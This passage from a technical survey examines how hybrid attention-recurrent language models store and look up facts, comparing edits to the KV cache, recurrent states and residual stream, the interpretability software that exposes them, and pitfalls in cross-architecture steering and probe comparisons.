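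The recurrent memory does hold some facts. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists of related words and asked whether a particular word was on the list. With the recurrent memory alone, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 98 per cent of words on the list and 10 per cent of unrelated words. But it also answered yes for 87 per cent of absent words closely associated with the list, such as "sleep" after "bed", "pillow" and "dream". The recurrent memory seems to keep the topic of a list much better than its exact words.

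### Mixing the memories of two contexts

A hybrid normally updates both memories at every token, so a full KV cache never occurs alongside an empty recurrent state. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this unnatural combination could cause part of the collapse in their results. Their second procedure, state-swap, avoids empty memories.

One experiment used two contexts, A and B, each with its own language instruction and its own dictionary, which gave the same key different values. The model read each context separately, then was asked for the value of a key using the KV cache from A and the recurrent memory from B. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave A's value in B's language, and in Falcon-H1-3B, 99 per cent did. The reverse combination followed the same pattern. The pattern held in 87 to 89 per cent of cases for Falcon-H1-7B and 71 to 72 per cent for Falcon-H1-34B. The failures were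 in the language of the answer, while the value always came from the KV cache.

This is stronger evidence than split-prefill because both memories come from real contexts, although combining memories from different contexts is still unusual. State-swap also can't confirm the zeros in the table, because it only shows which memory the model follows when the two conflict. A model that follows its KV cache might still be able to retrieve something from its recurrent memory alone.

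Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, had already claimed that retrieval in hybrids depends only on attention. They switched off all attention heads in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba, and none of the models could then find a piece of information hidden in a long text. That test removes both the attention mechanism and its KV cache. In split-prefill, the attention layers can still process the question, so the failure points more specifically to the missing cache.

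Removing all the layers of one type, by contrast, is too coarse a test to reveal this division of work. Borobia and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. Removing either type reduced accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks to about chance, but removing the same number of randomly chosen layers or paths as a control did about as much damage. Perplexity differed more clearly. In Falcon-H1, where every block contains both paths, it rose 53-fold without the recurrent paths and 3.2-fold without attention, so ordinary text prediction seems to depend more on the recurrent side. But answering a benchmark question requires both exact information from the prompt and a suitable form of answer, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these the model has lost.

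### How recurrent layers direct the lookup

Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers supply the information attention uses to select which fact to retrieve. Each of their prompts contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", a question about one key, and the start of the answer, so that the next token is the value.

They first cut off Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn and fed that layer's output directly to the unembedding matrix. The truncated model could not pick the right value until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer that they call the reader. They then edited the recurrent layers in blocks, each an unbroken run of recurrent layers between attention layers. Two blocks mattered, and they call the pair the Encode-Address circuit.

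The Encode block consists of the first three layers. Accuracy fell to 1 per cent without its recurrent outputs. A fitted linear map that processes each token separately could replace the block with no loss of accuracy, so in this task the block mainly preserves each token's identity. The Address block, layers 16 to 18, comes just before the reader and prepares the vector from which the reader forms its query.

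Zeng and colleagues tested the Address block in two ways, with very different results.

- Removal: they set the block's recurrent outputs to zero at every token. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, although the model's preference for the right value over an alternative fell by about half. The reader's attention on the right dictionary entry dropped from 0.83 to 0.06.
- Transplantation: they ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token from one run into the other. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the other prompt's question.

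In two other prompt formats, transplantation redirected 97 and 98 per cent of answers, while accuracy after removal was 100 and 76 per cent. Transplanting any other single block had no effect. The Address block's output also determined which entry the later attention layers, 23 and 27, used, but those layers recovered the answer when the block was removed. Removal alone would therefore have suggested that the block hardly matters.

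Zeng and colleagues located the target in the recurrent state with a further experiment. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own last token. This redirected 99 per cent of answers. Copying only the residual vector that enters the block at the last token redirected none.

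That result strongly supports the state as a site, but it doesn't show long-term storage. The supplied start of the answer repeats the key ("The value of mango is"), so the state has to hold the target for only a few tokens.

### Single layers and whole blocks

Researchers often test one layer at a time, and in hybrids this can make a good site look useless. The table compares edits to a whole Address block with edits to a single layer in it. The transplant columns give the percentage of answers that switched to the other prompt's value, and the removal columns give the accuracy after removal.

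| Model | Address block | Transplant, whole block | Transplant, best single layer | Removal, whole block | Removal, most damaging single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Layers 12–14 | 99 | 0 | 13 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Layers 16–18 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B | Layers 16–24 | 100 | 93 | 0 | 73 |

In both Qwen models, editing the site works almost perfectly when all three layers in the block are changed together, but not at all when only one is changed. This is probably because each layer adds some information about the target to the residual stream, so the two unedited layers still supply the original target and outweigh the edit. Granite 1B is an exception, because layer 23 accounts for most of the effect. Single-layer edits also worked for names in the pure Mamba-370M model.

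Transplanting a whole block is sometimes not enough to change the answer. Granite-4.0-H 7B has two readers, each preceded by an Address block. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted only the earlier block, the first reader attended to the new entry, but only 3 to 6 per cent of answers changed. Transplanting both blocks changed 90 to 100 per cent. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer, but transplanting five blocks together (15 layers) redirected 98 per cent of answers.

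An Address block from one model family can replace the one in another. The two families have different internal coordinates, so Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps between them and left the models' weights unchanged. Granite 1B answered 92 per cent of questions correctly with the Address block from Qwen3.5-0.8B, compared with 1 per cent when the block was missing. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 95 per cent with Granite's block, compared with 30 per cent without one. The fitted maps alone can't explain these results, because accuracy was at most 28 per cent when a plain linear map replaced the block or when the donor block lacked its recurrent outputs.

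The exchange worked less well between the larger models. A Qwen3.5-9B block in place of both Granite 7B blocks gave 94 per cent. In the other direction, accuracy was only 46 per cent, compared with 35 per cent without a block and 75 per cent for the intact model. (Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen off after layer 19 in this test, to stop later readers from compensating.)

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 hybrids seem to direct retrieval in much the same way, but the layers involved differ from model to model. Editing one block is enough to change the answers in Qwen3.5-9B, but would barely change them in Granite 7B.

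### How both results can hold

Afendulev and colleagues found that a hybrid model can't retrieve a dictionary value from its recurrent memory alone. Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent state determines which value the model retrieves. These results are compatible because the two groups captured the state at different times. Afendulev and colleagues saved it before the model read the question, when the state could hold the dictionary but not the key to look up. Zeng and colleagues copied it after the question, when the state held the requested key.

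This would explain the results of split-prefill's three conditions. With only the KV cache, the recurrent layers start empty, but they read the question, pick up the key and direct attention to the right dictionary entry in the cache. With only the recurrent memory, they can still pick up the key, but attention has no entries to search. With both, the model has everything it needs. This explanation is an inference from the two papers, which tested different prompts and didn't combine their methods.

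Another result from Afendulev and colleagues supports this. When they kept Qwen3.5-4B's full recurrent memory but only the KV cache of the lower half of its attention layers, the model could no longer retrieve facts. Zeng and colleagues found that the readers in this model are layers 19, 23 and 27. All three are in the upper half, so the edit deleted the cache entries they read.

Kale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other hybrids and a harder task. Their prompts contain facts such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", followed by a question about where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to infer her name and then look up her location. They copied the residual vector at the last token into a prompt with different facts. Copying it just before the last attention layer in Nemotron-H raised the score of Alice's location in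 the *new* prompt, so the vector at that point carried her name as a key for the lookup.

When the answers were numbers, copying the vector one layer later no longer had this effect in Nemotron-H and Granite, because attention had already used the key. A linear probe could still read the key from the stream, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy could lead to one where the key is perfectly readable but an edit comes too late.

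The last experiment by Kale and colleagues is evidence that retrieval doesn't depend on attention alone. In several hybrids, a few recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. They replaced only the states of those layers, using states from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of Alice's new location against her original one, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and 1.3 to 1.7 in the other three. However, the original location usually stayed the most likely answer, and Nemotron-H showed almost no such effect when the answers were numbers.

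This weak retrieval is consistent with zero accuracy in split-prefill, because a state can change the probability of the right answer without the model ever producing it. But Kale and colleagues didn't run this test on Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1, so it is unclear whether their recurrent states can supply facts in the same way.

Training may also affect how much retrieval the recurrent state does. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted a transformer into a hybrid that kept only 2 per cent of its attention heads, chosen for their role in retrieval. The hybrid recovered more than 95 per cent of the transformer's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. With those heads in place, its recurrent states could shrink to an eighth of their size with limited loss. Bick and colleagues conclude that large recurrent states often compensate for missing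 attention. Results on where a pure Mamba model stores facts may therefore not carry over to hybrids.

### Matching the site to the target

So the better memory to edit in a hybrid may depend on whether the target is a fact or a way of answering, though this is also an inference. The experiments copied or deleted whole memories, and a steering vector that adds one direction to a memory may work less well.

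| Target | Most promising site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fact stated in the prompt | KV cache at the tokens that state it | Inferred from split-prefill and state-swap |
| Which fact the model looks up | Recurrent states of the Address blocks, or the residual stream just before the reader | Tested directly by transplantation |
| Language or persona | Recurrent states of all layers | Tested by state-swap for language and by split-prefill for both; steering vectors untested |

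The last row is consistent with RWKV-5 writing a story in French after a single edit to its state. But RWKV-5 has no KV cache, so that example doesn't show whether the recurrent state or the KV cache would work better in a hybrid. To replace a fact, researchers could adapt methods that already steer pure transformers through the KV cache, but they would also have to consider the recurrent states, which may still carry traces of the old fact. The opposite problem may have affected Wang and Reid's edits to Nemotron-3.5, which changed the recurrent states but left the original KV cache in place.

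The KV cache may be the better place to monitor whether a model can still quote an instruction, and the recurrent state may be better for predicting whether the model will follow it. None of these studies compared probes trained on the two memories. Afendulev and colleagues leave that comparison to future work and caution that their results show what each memory does during generation, which may differ from what it contains.

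The residual stream remains a good site, but the choice of layer can matter a lot. In Qwen3.5-9B, the last token's vector has no influence on the lookup when it enters layer 16. By the input to layer 19, the stream contains the information that decides the answer. An SAE trained on the stream before layer 16 could therefore miss the lookup target even if it reconstructed the stream well. The released SAE for layer 18 of Qwen3.5-4B may be better placed, since that model's first reader is also layer 19, but it is not yet known whether any of its features represent the target.

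In a hybrid, researchers should start by testing each run of recurrent layers between attention layers as a single block. In Qwen3.5-9B, this means testing eight blocks instead of 24 layers, which also reduces the risk of chance findings. If no block has an effect, they should next edit several together, since the larger models spread the computation over many blocks. Once an edit works, they can narrow it down to fewer layers. Copying activations from a matched prompt is a better first test than deleting a block, because another part of the model may compensate for the missing one.

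## How software decides which sites get tested

Zeng and colleagues transplanted recurrent states in Qwen3.5, which requires software that can copy states from one run into another. Interpretability libraries make this easy for the residual stream, but often leave users to work out how to do it for the recurrent state. If researchers mostly test what their library exposes, the residual stream is a popular site partly because it is convenient.

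The published studies support only a weak version of the claim that software decides which sites get tested. Software affects how much work it takes to test a site, and sometimes whether an edit there has any effect, but it hasn't stopped researchers from testing the recurrent state.

### Hooks and fused kernels

A hook is a function that runs when a model reaches a chosen point in its computation. It receives the activation at that point and can save it or replace it. Activation patching does both. But a library can place a hook only where the program holds the activation as a separate tensor.

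Hooks often can't reach the recurrent state at each token. Updating the state token by token is slow on a GPU, largely because the state has to be moved between the main memory and the small, fast memory on the chip at every step. A fused kernel, a single GPU program that does the work of several, avoids this by keeping the state in fast memory while it processes all the tokens. It returns only the readouts and perhaps the final state, so the intermediate states are discarded before any hook can run.

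Phylliida's *Mamba Lens* rewrites the original Mamba with 22 named hooks per layer, including one for the state after each token. By default, the code updates the state in a Python loop. Users can switch to Mamba's official kernel, which is faster but removes six hooks, including those for the decay, the write weights and the state. A second option speeds up the short convolution but removes the hook on its raw output. With both options on, users can still patch the residual stream, the gate and the layer output, so the fast settings favour the sites that transformer researchers already use.

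Even readable implementations of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet that don't use a fused kernel may not compute the state at every token. They usually process a prompt in chunks of tokens, compute the readouts within each chunk from an attention-like matrix, and form the state only at the end of the chunk.

### Three ways to reach the state

The most direct workaround is a slow Python loop like the one in MambaLens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the loop runs 64,000 state updates for Mamba-2.8B, while the kernel is called only once for each of the model's 64 layers. Saving the state at every token and layer also takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, the states for that text fill 10.5 GB, while the residual vectors at every layer fill 0.3 GB. The states of Mamba-2 2.7B would fill 84 GB.

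A second method uses the cache, which stores the model's memory between calls during generation. The experimenter runs the model up to token t, edits the states in the cache and lets the model continue. A single edit takes only two calls, and the fused kernel can stay on. But reading the state after every token requires processing the text one token at a time, so a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 calls instead of one.

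These two methods edit the state at slightly different moments. The MambaLens hook runs before the layer computes the readout y_t, so the edit can change the prediction made at token t. The cache stores the state after the layer has used it to compute y_t, so an edit there first matters at token t + 1. Editing the cache after the last token of a prompt therefore can't change the first word of the answer. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by copying states after the second-to-last token.

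The third option is to save the recurrence's inputs and recompute the states afterwards. For each token, this means saving 5,120 convolution outputs, 5,120 step sizes and 16 write weights per Mamba-2.8B layer, about an eighth as many numbers as the state contains. For Mamba-2 2.7B, it means saving less than a hundredth as many.

Recomputing is mainly a way to read the state, but the algebra of the recurrence also allows edits. If someone adds d to one layer's state at token t₀, the readout at a later token t changes by exactly

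C_t A_t … A_(t₀+1) d

as long as the text stays the same. The experimenter can compute this change and add it to the readout at each token, which has the same effect on the rest of the model as editing the state. This requires a hook on the readout but no access to the kernel's memory. To edit several layers, the experimenter has to work upwards, because an edit in one layer changes the decay and readout weights in the layers above.

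### States that change in place

The cache method can go wrong if several test conditions share one cache. Young notes that Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet code overwrites its state in place instead of creating a new tensor, so Young made a deep copy of the cache for each condition.

Suppose the saved state is the single number 8, and the next token halves the state and adds 1. Without an edit, the new state is 5. If the experimenter first adds 4, the new state is 7, so the edit's true effect is 2. Now suppose both conditions use the same cache and the unedited one runs first. The edited condition then starts from 5 instead of 8, adds 4, and ends at 5.5, so the edit's effect appears to be 0.5. If the edited condition ran first, the effect would appear to be 2.5.

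A deep copy solves this because it duplicates the tensors as well as their container. An ordinary Python copy duplicates only the container, so both copies still point to the same tensors. Deep copies take little memory for a recurrent model, since all the states and convolution buffers of Mamba-2.8B take up about 25 MB at four bytes per number.

Another fault in the same model's code could erase a state edit. According to *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, a correction to Hugging Face's transformers library, the Gated DeltaNet layers used the saved state only when the next call contained a single token. If the call contained several tokens, the layers restarted from a zero state without warning. An experimenter who edited the state and then supplied a whole question would have seen no effect, however good the site was. Afendulev and colleagues checked that loading the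 recurrent memory changed their models' output, and a similar check would expose this fault.

### What the libraries expose

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created to study GPT-2-style models, shows how a library's design affects which models it covers. Until version 3, its developers rewrote every supported architecture as a variant of one common transformer. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, says support for new models lagged behind the field as a result. Version 3, released in April, keeps Hugging Face's code and places hooks around its components. Coverage rose from roughly two dozen model families to 48 architectures, including two Mamba architectures and several hybrids. Larson calls the support for state-space and hybrid models rough and preliminary.

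Wrapping existing code makes it easier to add a model, but it places the hooks at the boundaries between components, and the recurrence usually happens inside one. The June 2026 documentation for TransformerLens lists hooks for Mamba's projections and short convolution but none for the recurrent state. Its developers have since added an optional slow scan for Mamba-1, which may narrow this gap. The automated benchmark for other architectures excludes state-space models because it is designed for the layout of a transformer, but separate tests cover Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

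TransformerLens rewrites part of the Qwen3.5 layer to expose more of it. Its `gated_delta_net` module lists hooks for the queries, keys and values before and after the convolution, and for the writing strength, decay, gate and readout. These are nearly enough to recompute the state matrix, which has no hook. The user also has to normalise the listed queries and keys, which the fused kernel does internally. Comparing the recomputed readouts with the model's would show whether anything else is missing.

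| Library and models | Recurrent state | Write | Gate | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLens: Mamba-1 | Yes, after each token | Yes, through its factors | Yes | Yes |
| TransformerLens: Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | No hook listed in June 2026 | Yes, through its factors | Yes, as part of the input projection | While reading the prompt |
| TransformerLens: Qwen3.5 | No hook | Through its factors, while reading the prompt | While reading the prompt | While reading the prompt |

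None of these has a separate hook for the finished write. This hardly matters in MambaLens, because adding a matrix to the state just after token t has the same effect as adding it to that token's write.

While a Qwen3.5 model generates text, only the hooks on each layer's input and output run. A researcher who tries to add a steering vector to the values at every token therefore edits only the prompt, and may not notice. As the edit decays, the model may return to its normal behaviour, which would look like evidence that steering through the write doesn't last. An edit to the layer output would continue throughout the answer and seem more effective.

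The convolution hook can also produce a false null result. TransformerLens' *depthwise_conv1d module* gives the convolution's output before the model trims it. With a filter four tokens wide, a ten-token text has 13 output positions, and the model discards the last three. Index −1, which Python programmers usually use for the last position, refers to one of the discarded positions here, so an edit there has no effect.

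The nnsight library wraps any PyTorch model and lets the user read and edit the inputs and outputs of its modules, so a new recurrent architecture doesn't need its own adapter. The user can reach the gate and the convolution when the model's code computes them outside a fused kernel. The user can also edit the write through its inputs and the state through the cache, but has to find the right tensors in the model's code.

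SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, trains on activations that another program extracts from the model, so it can't train on a state that program doesn't extract. According to recurrentlens, a newer package for SAEs on Mamba, SAELens has code for Mamba, but an issue about it (#311) has been open since October 2024. This description comes from a competing project and could be confirmed in SAELens's issue tracker. Even if it is accurate, an open issue doesn't mean that Mamba fails to run.

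The first release of recurrentlens supports Mamba-130M and Mamba-2 1.3B, with Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-7 and Jamba planned. It is labelled an alpha version and has functions to train an SAE and steer with its features. Its stated aim is to treat the recurrent state as a central concern, but the documentation names only one site, the output of a layer's last projection. The documented interface has no way to read or edit the state, the write, the gate or the convolution. Three trained SAEs were promised in the first release for version 0.1.1, but that version's page still lists them as planned.

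### A layer output labelled as the stream

recurrentlens calls its default site a "residual-stream analog". The output of the last projection has the same width as the residual stream, but it is the layer output, which holds only what one layer adds.

Suppose that the stream has three coordinates and that the first is large when the text is in French.

| Case | Stream before the layer | Layer output | Stream after the layer |
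|---|---|---|---|
| The layer ignores French | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 1) |
| The layer removes French | (4, 0, 1) | (−4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |

In the first case, a probe on the stream after the layer detects French easily, but a probe on the layer output does not. An SAE trained on such outputs would not be expected to learn a French feature. In the second case, the layer output has a large value for French just as the feature disappears from the stream.

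The default site matters most in comparisons between architectures. If someone trained SAEs on a transformer's residual stream and on recurrentlens's default site in Mamba, many of the transformer's features would have no match in Mamba. The choice of site could cause this mismatch even if the two models' residual streams contained the same features.

The wrong label is sometimes harmless for steering. In the first case, adding (3, 0, 0) to the layer output gives a final stream of (7, 2, 1), the same as adding it to the stream after the layer. But the label matters when multiplying, because doubling the layer output gives a stream of (4, 4, 1), while doubling the stream gives (8, 4, 2). A steering vector calculated from average layer outputs can also miss what earlier layers contributed.

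MambaLens has separate hooks for the two sites, one on the layer output before the addition and another on the stream after it. It also has two hooks at the start of each layer that return the same values but differ in what they edit. One changes the stream itself, so the edit reaches every later layer, while the other changes a copy that only the current layer reads.

Identical or similar hook names can refer to different activations, both across libraries and within one model. In MambaLens, `hook_ssm_output` is the readout before the gate, which has 5,120 numbers in a 2.8B model. In TransformerLens' `ssm2_mixer` module, `hook_ssm_out` is the layer output, which has 2,560 numbers in a Mamba-2 model of the same width. Within a single Qwen3.5 model, `hook_q` refers to queries straight after their projection in the attention layers, but in the Gated DeltaNet layers it refers to queries after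 the short convolution, which already contain information from the previous three tokens.

TransformerLens can also compute implicit attention for Gated DeltaNet, but its documented formula omits the layer's erasure step. A value that a later token has overwritten would therefore still appear to contribute.

### Studies that wrote their own code

Many researchers have worked on the other sites anyway, which is the best evidence against the stronger claim. Paulo and colleagues edited recurrent states, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched a short convolution, and Young released the code that replaces single writes. MambaLens may itself have been built in response to a research question, since its worked example patches the states of Mamba-370M on the same kind of name task that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied.

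Wang, Ge and colleagues provide a more direct test. They patched Mamba-130M's recurrent states but trained their SAEs on its residual stream, so a lack of software doesn't explain the choice. They wanted to compare Mamba with a transformer, and the residual stream was the only site where they could train the same kind of SAE on both.

Most of the SAEs released for Qwen3.5 use the residual stream, which is easier to access with existing hooks and smaller than the recurrent state. Better hooks would make it easier to train SAEs on the state, but wouldn't reduce its size. It is unclear from the releases alone whether convenience or size mattered more in the choice of site.

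## What a fair comparison between architectures requires

A researcher comparing a transformer with a recurrent model has to decide which sites to match, even if software can access all of them. One option is to match sites by name and compare the two residual streams. Another is to match them by function and compare the recurrent state with the KV cache, since each holds what its model has kept from earlier tokens. The two options can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

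### Same name or same job

The residual stream is nearly the same object in transformers and Mamba, so anyone who wants to know whether a transformer steering tool will work on Mamba needs to compare the two architectures there.

Two tensors with the same name can still differ, though. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The standard code for Mamba returns a block's own output and the residual stream separately, before adding them, so saving only the residual tensor gives the stream from one block too early. The error is about 31 per cent of the vector's length in the middle of the model and over 90 per cent at either end. In Pythia's code, the last vector in the saved list has already gone through the final normalisation. Jiang avoided both problems by using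 the same code for every probe and edit, which reads and writes the stream just after each block.

Matching components by function makes more sense when the claim is about memory. If someone argues that a compressed memory makes a model easier to steer, comparing residual streams doesn't test that argument.

The obvious objection is that a KV cache keeps a separate entry for every token, while a recurrent state merges all the tokens into one sum. An experimenter can get around part of this by editing what a single token contributes. In an attention head, the output at token t is a weighted sum of the stored values:

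o_t = w_(t,1) v_1 + w_(t,2) v_2 + … + w_(t,t) v_t

Adding d to the value stored for token i changes this output by w_(t,i) d, provided that the queries and keys stay the same. In a Mamba-2 head, adding d to the value that token i writes changes the readout at token t by

α_t … α_(i+1) (k_i · q_t) d

In both cases the later token receives the same vector d, scaled by how well its query matches token i. But the value cached by attention doesn't decay, so a much later query can still retrieve it at full strength, while a Mamba-2 head can't recover what it has lost to decay.

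| Job | In a transformer | In Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry everything from the past | KV cache of all layers | Recurrent states and convolution buffers of all layers |
| Store what one token contributes | That token's key and value | That token's write |
| Bring past information to the current token | Attention output | Readout |
| Pass information to the next layer | Residual stream | Residual stream |

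The last row shows that the two ways of matching are the same for the stream. They differ in whether comparing the stream alone is enough. It is enough for testing whether a tool transfers unchanged, but any claim about the advantages of a recurrent memory requires an experiment that also includes the transformer's memory.

Paulo and colleagues made a claim of the second kind. They expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers because of their compressed state, and concluded that the state can improve some of the techniques. But they edited a memory only in the recurrent models. Wang and Reid likewise edited Pythia's residual stream but not its KV cache. This omission probably matters little for Mamba-1's lead over Pythia in the naming test, because guarded edits to Mamba-1's stream alone produced that lead. It matters more for the two-hop questions, where guarded edits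 to Mamba-3's state worked better than edits to its stream. We can't attribute that result to recurrence without running the same test on a transformer's cache.

### Steering through the KV cache

The missing control is a one-time edit to a transformer's key-value cache. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used such an edit in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* to make small transformers reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts, one with worked examples that spelled out the reasoning and one with examples that gave only the answers. They then averaged the differences between the paired prompts' keys and values at the last token to get a key vector and a value vector for each layer. After the model had read a new prompt as usual, they added these vectors, each with its own multiplier, to the cached key and value of one token in every layer, and made no further edits.

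A cache edit needs to be timed as carefully as an edit to a recurrent state. Belitsky and colleagues add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt so that the edited entry is already in the cache when the model predicts the first word of its answer.

The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Activation steering here means the contrastive method Paulo and colleagues used.

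| Benchmark | No edit | Activation steering | Cache steering | Models where cache steering did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 49.1 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 3 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 6 of 6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 5 of 6 |

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons, by about one percentage point on average. This small lead has more than one possible cause, because the methods differ in the number of layers they change and the duration of the change, as well as the site. Activation steering usually changes one layer at every generated token, while cache steering changes every layer once. Answer length is a more direct measure than accuracy of whether the model reasons step by step. With cache steering, the length of Llama-3.1-8B's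 answers rose from 156 to 297 tokens, so a single edit to a transformer's memory can shape a long answer. The French story that RWKV-5 wrote after one edit to its state is therefore not evidence that it can do something transformers can't.

Later work shows that keys and values in the KV cache should be treated as separate sites. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that editing both keys and values cut coherence to 27 per cent, while editing values alone steered two models without such damage. Transformers of this kind rotate each key, but not each value, by an angle that depends on its position, so averaging keys from different positions may not produce a sensible key. Belitsky and colleagues did edit keys successfully, but with a multiplier of about 0.3, compared with about 6 for values. In *Knowledge Packs*, the middle third of the layers accounted for the whole effect, much as the middle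 layers did for residual steering in Mamba and RWKV.

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a short text, such as a description of a personality trait, into keys and values and adds them to a few selected layers, leaving the existing entries unchanged. On personality tests the method beat activation steering in all four comparisons. When the models had to change their manner mid-conversation, Qwen3-30B followed the new style better with the added entries (0.82 against 0.53) and Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse (1.52 against 1.55). Judges rated the quality of the text lower in both models. A recurrent state has no room for an extra entry. The nearest equivalent would be an extra write, which fades and overlaps with everything else in the state.

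None of these studies includes a recurrent model. They show that editing memory works in transformers, and on some tasks works at least as well as editing the stream. A study that reports an advantage for the recurrent state therefore needs to show that the KV cache doesn't offer the same advantage.

### How the chosen row decides the verdict

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the percentage-point increase in how often a model shows a target behaviour after an edit.

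| Invented example | Transformer | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the residual stream | 30 | 22 |
| Edit to the memory (KV cache or recurrent state) | 14 | 26 |

Matching sites by name (first row) gives the transformer an 8-point lead in steering, while matching them by job (second row) gives the recurrent model a 12-point lead. Both measurements are correct, but if each model uses its best site, the transformer leads by 4 points, 30 to 26.

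The claim that a recurrent state offers extra leverage depends on all four numbers. Moving the edit from the stream to the memory adds 4 points in the recurrent model and subtracts 16 in the transformer, a difference of 20 points in favour of the recurrent memory.

Suppose the transformer's memory edit had scored 38 instead of 14. Moving the edit to memory would then add 8 points in the transformer and 4 in the recurrent model, so memory would be the better site in both. Someone who hadn't tested that edit in the transformer would see the same 4-point gain whether its score was 14 or 38, and might draw the same conclusion.

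### Choosing a layer on the data that scores it

A comparison with all four cells filled in can still be biased, commonly because it tests every layer and reports only the best result. Even if a steering vector has no real effect, its measured effect varies by chance across layers. If this noise is independent and normally distributed, the largest of 32 measurements averages about 2.1 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 64 about 2.3. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a useless vector would appear to add about 4 points on average in a 32-layer transformer and nearly 5 in a 64-layer Mamba.

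The deeper model's advantage is small, especially since neighbouring layers tend to behave alike. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer in their steering tests, which would have favoured Mamba, so this advantage can't explain why Mamba's response was somewhat weaker. A bigger problem is that reporting the best layer inflates the results for both models.

Ties between layers can also make a comparison misleading. In one of Jiang's tasks, predicting how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested, probes reached a perfect score at several neighbouring layers, so the "best" layer of a four-layer Mamba was the third in some training runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction lowered the model's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14 per cent at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth. If the results had been averaged over the runs, this difference would have looked like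 random variation in the model. Jiang instead used the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the best score.

Choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting the effect on another corrects the larger bias, because the chance part of the first result averages out to zero on the new questions. Each measurement also needs its own choice of layer. In a fine-tuned Mamba-130M, Jiang's probe for bracket depth worked best in the last of 24 layers, but removing the probe's direction there lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same kind of edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points.

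*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a demonstration in which a scan seemed to show brain activity in a dead salmon, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of places tested. The paper argues that such corrections won't be enough for AI, since several structures in a network can each explain the same behaviour. Testing on separate data will therefore show whether an effect at a layer is real, but not whether the effect could also arise elsewhere.

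### Probes with too many inputs

A linear probe with d inputs can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to d + 1 examples, provided the examples are in general position. With 10,000 training examples from Mamba-2.8B, a probe on one layer's state (81,920 inputs) can therefore fit random labels perfectly, whereas a probe on the residual stream (2,560 inputs) can't. Held-out examples reveal this overfitting only if they share no misleading features with the training examples. Often the same words appear in both sets, and a probe that has memorised those words will do well on the test for the wrong reason.

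Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, to predict each word's part of speech. As a control, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the real labels, at 97.3, but it also scored 92.8 on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

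Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two sites. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent). But its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second layer, at 31.4, because individual words are easier to recognise from the first. The ranking of stream and state could reverse in the same way.

The control probe must have access to any shortcut the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for probes that detect a position in the text instead of the property of interest. It shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position and gives the control probe the same settings as the real one. The real probes still outperformed the controls by about 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This shuffling suits recurrent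 states well because a state starts at zero and accumulates information as the model processes text, so a probe may easily detect position.

A site can have low selectivity even if it contains the property the researcher wants, because a site that identifies every word clearly also makes random labels easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe read from an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Comparisons should therefore report the raw accuracies alongside selectivity.

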